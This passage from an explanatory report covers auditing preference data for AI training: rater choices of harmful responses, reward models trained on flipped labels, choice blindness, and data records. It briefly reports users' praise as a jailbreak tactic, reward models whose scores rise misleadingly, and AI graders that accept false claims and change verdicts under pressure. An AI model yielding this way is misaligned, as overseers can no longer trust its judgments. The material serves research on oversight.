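The Arena audits show that harmful responses often won, but correcting the labels doesn't explain why people chose them. Voters probably noticed the harmful content in most of these cases, because a refusal is hard to miss and Arena's voters write their own requests. Someone who asks for violent or sexual fiction knows what the compliant response will contain. Movva and colleagues also removed every pair with an explicit refusal and found that responses which avoided sexual content were still at the same disadvantage, so annoyance at refusals can't be the whole explanation.

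Chat logs support this view. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that messages whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen messages. In examples they read, users praised a model for not refusing an improper request. Some of the praise was part of a jailbreak, intended to encourage the model to continue.

None of this applies to harm that the user didn't ask for, such as botulism from following bad instructions for preserving green beans. The audits contain almost no information about such cases.

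Raters' written comments are another easy source of evidence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) searches them for words such as "evasive" and "cop-out" to find complaints about refusals. Such a complaint shows that the rater noticed the refusal, but not that she noticed what was wrong with the other response.

An experiment could separate the causes. Researchers would take pairs in which the harmful response won and randomly assign new participants to four versions of the task, each adding something to the one before. The percentages below are invented examples of how often the harmful response might win.

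| What participants see | Requested harmful content | Dangerous canning advice |
|---|---|---|
| The original pair | 80% | 80% |
| The key passage in each response highlighted | 78% | 65% |
| A reliable explanation of each highlighted passage | 75% | 15% |
| An instruction that safety comes first | 30% | 10% |

In the canning example, highlighting lowers the share of people who choose the harmful response by 15 points, which suggests that some had not noticed the boiling step. The explanation lowers it by another 50 points, so far more people had read the step but couldn't judge it. With the requested content, highlighting and the explanation make almost no difference, but the instruction lowers the share by 45 points. Those participants knew about the harm but hadn't been told that it should count. The 30% who still choose the harmful response either don't mind the harm or don't agree that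 the response is harmful.

Highlighting could also hint at the answer the researchers want, so both responses need it. Some pairs should contain only harmless passages, to show whether highlights alone make people suspicious. For the first kind of harm, participants should ideally write their own requests, because people may be stricter about content that somebody else wanted.

### Why a reward model's accuracy can look normal

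Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they held back from training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu measured how sensitive this check is to bad labels. He trained reward models on Anthropic's data after randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the 160,800 training pairs, then tested them on pairs whose labels he hadn't changed. He used two architectures, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion.

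Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 20% lowered it by 2.5 points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The reward signal, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, weakened much faster. It halved for the smaller model when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and for the larger one when 32.6% were wrong.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain the difference. If a share ε of labels are flipped at random, a response that should win with probability p appears to win with probability:

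p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Suppose A should beat B 90% of the time. With no flipped labels, the gap between their scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If 10% of labels are flipped, A appears to win 82% of the time and the gap is 1.52. With 30% flipped, A appears to win 66% of the time and the gap is 0.66. A still has the higher score in every case, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

A smaller gap isn't always harmful, because a developer can partly compensate for it by training harder. But the mistakes affected which responses the reward models preferred. Wu had each model choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 requests. The more labels he had swapped, the less the chosen responses improved, as judged by a reward model trained on the original data. With half the labels swapped, the choices were no better than random. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had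 more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress.

It also mattered which pairs were mislabeled. Wu ran two more tests, each swapping 30% of labels. Swaps in the pairs with the clearest differences left the signal largely intact, while swaps in the closest calls nearly destroyed it.

Missed hazards are harder to detect than these random swaps. If hazards should decide 2% of comparisons and the reward model gets all of them wrong, its measured accuracy can fall by at most two percentage points, and only if the held-back labels are right. Those labels usually come from the same raters, so if most of them chose the friendly canning advice, the reward model is marked correct for preferring it too. Wu's tests could detect 10% corruption, but they required several reward models or a reference model trained on clean data. Developers need a separate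 test for each important safety hazard, with answers checked by experts.

### What raters' explanations can reveal

Another common check is to ask raters why they made a choice. Wu's human experiment suggests that these explanations can be misleading. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's data. After some choices, they saw a new page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. Four times per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice such a swap.

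Participants explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so they missed or accepted 91%. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The response swapped in for it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, but the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The explanations fell into four groups:

| Explanation | Number of swaps | Share |
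|---|---|---|
| Pointed out that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described something in the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described something in the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either response | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 explanations in the third row clearly justify a response that the person had rejected. In the second row, people seem to have remembered their real choice even though they didn't object. Some may have noticed the swap but assumed it was a technical fault, or they may not have wanted to complain. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected later described the swaps in a questionnaire.

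A missed swap doesn't show that the rater was careless when choosing. She may have read both responses closely, found them about equally good, and then trusted the page, which showed only one response and no "A" or "B" label to remind her which one she had chosen. A rater could also spot a swap from the opening sentence without having read the dangerous advice further down. To measure attention during the choice, researchers need reading records or planted hazards.

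The swap came after participants had chosen, and their original choices would normally go into the training data, so the result does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a choice was considered or stable. Repeating the pair later, with both responses visible, is a better test of stability.

The study has other limits. The responses were at most 500 characters, and language models classified most of the explanations. Professional rating platforms often keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice.

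Some AI graders were vulnerable to a similar trick. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. Four models became much easier to fool when they had initially given only a choice, with no reasoning to look back at. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

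Social pressure worked far better. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said the other response was much better, the median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may switch less often. A developer who discusses a grader's verdict with it should keep the first verdict, because the second may only repeat what the developer said.

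### Records to keep

Many of these checks are impossible if the dataset contains only the two responses and the winner. Lyu's method stores the properties assigned to each response and the rules that turned them into a preference, so anyone can recompute a label and see where it came from. Lyu stresses that this makes a label reproducible, not correct. For human ratings, a developer should keep at least:

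- **Rater identity.** A code in place of a name is enough to connect one person's ratings and find shared blind spots.
- **Time.** This includes when each rating started and ended and its position in the session, so that fatigue is visible.
- **Reading coverage.** The software can record how much of each response appeared on the screen and whether the rater reached the end.
- **Individual votes and doubts.** The record should include every rater's choice, along with any "cannot tell" answers and comments.
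- **Repeated items.** Both answers are useful, together with the time between them.
- **Instructions and sources.** Each rating needs the version of the form the rater saw and the name of the model that wrote each response.
- **Detection rates for each safety property.** Known-answer items can show how often raters catch dangerous medical advice, for example, and how often they wrongly flag safe advice.
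- **Corrections.** If an audit changes a label, the original choice and the reason for the change should remain in the data.
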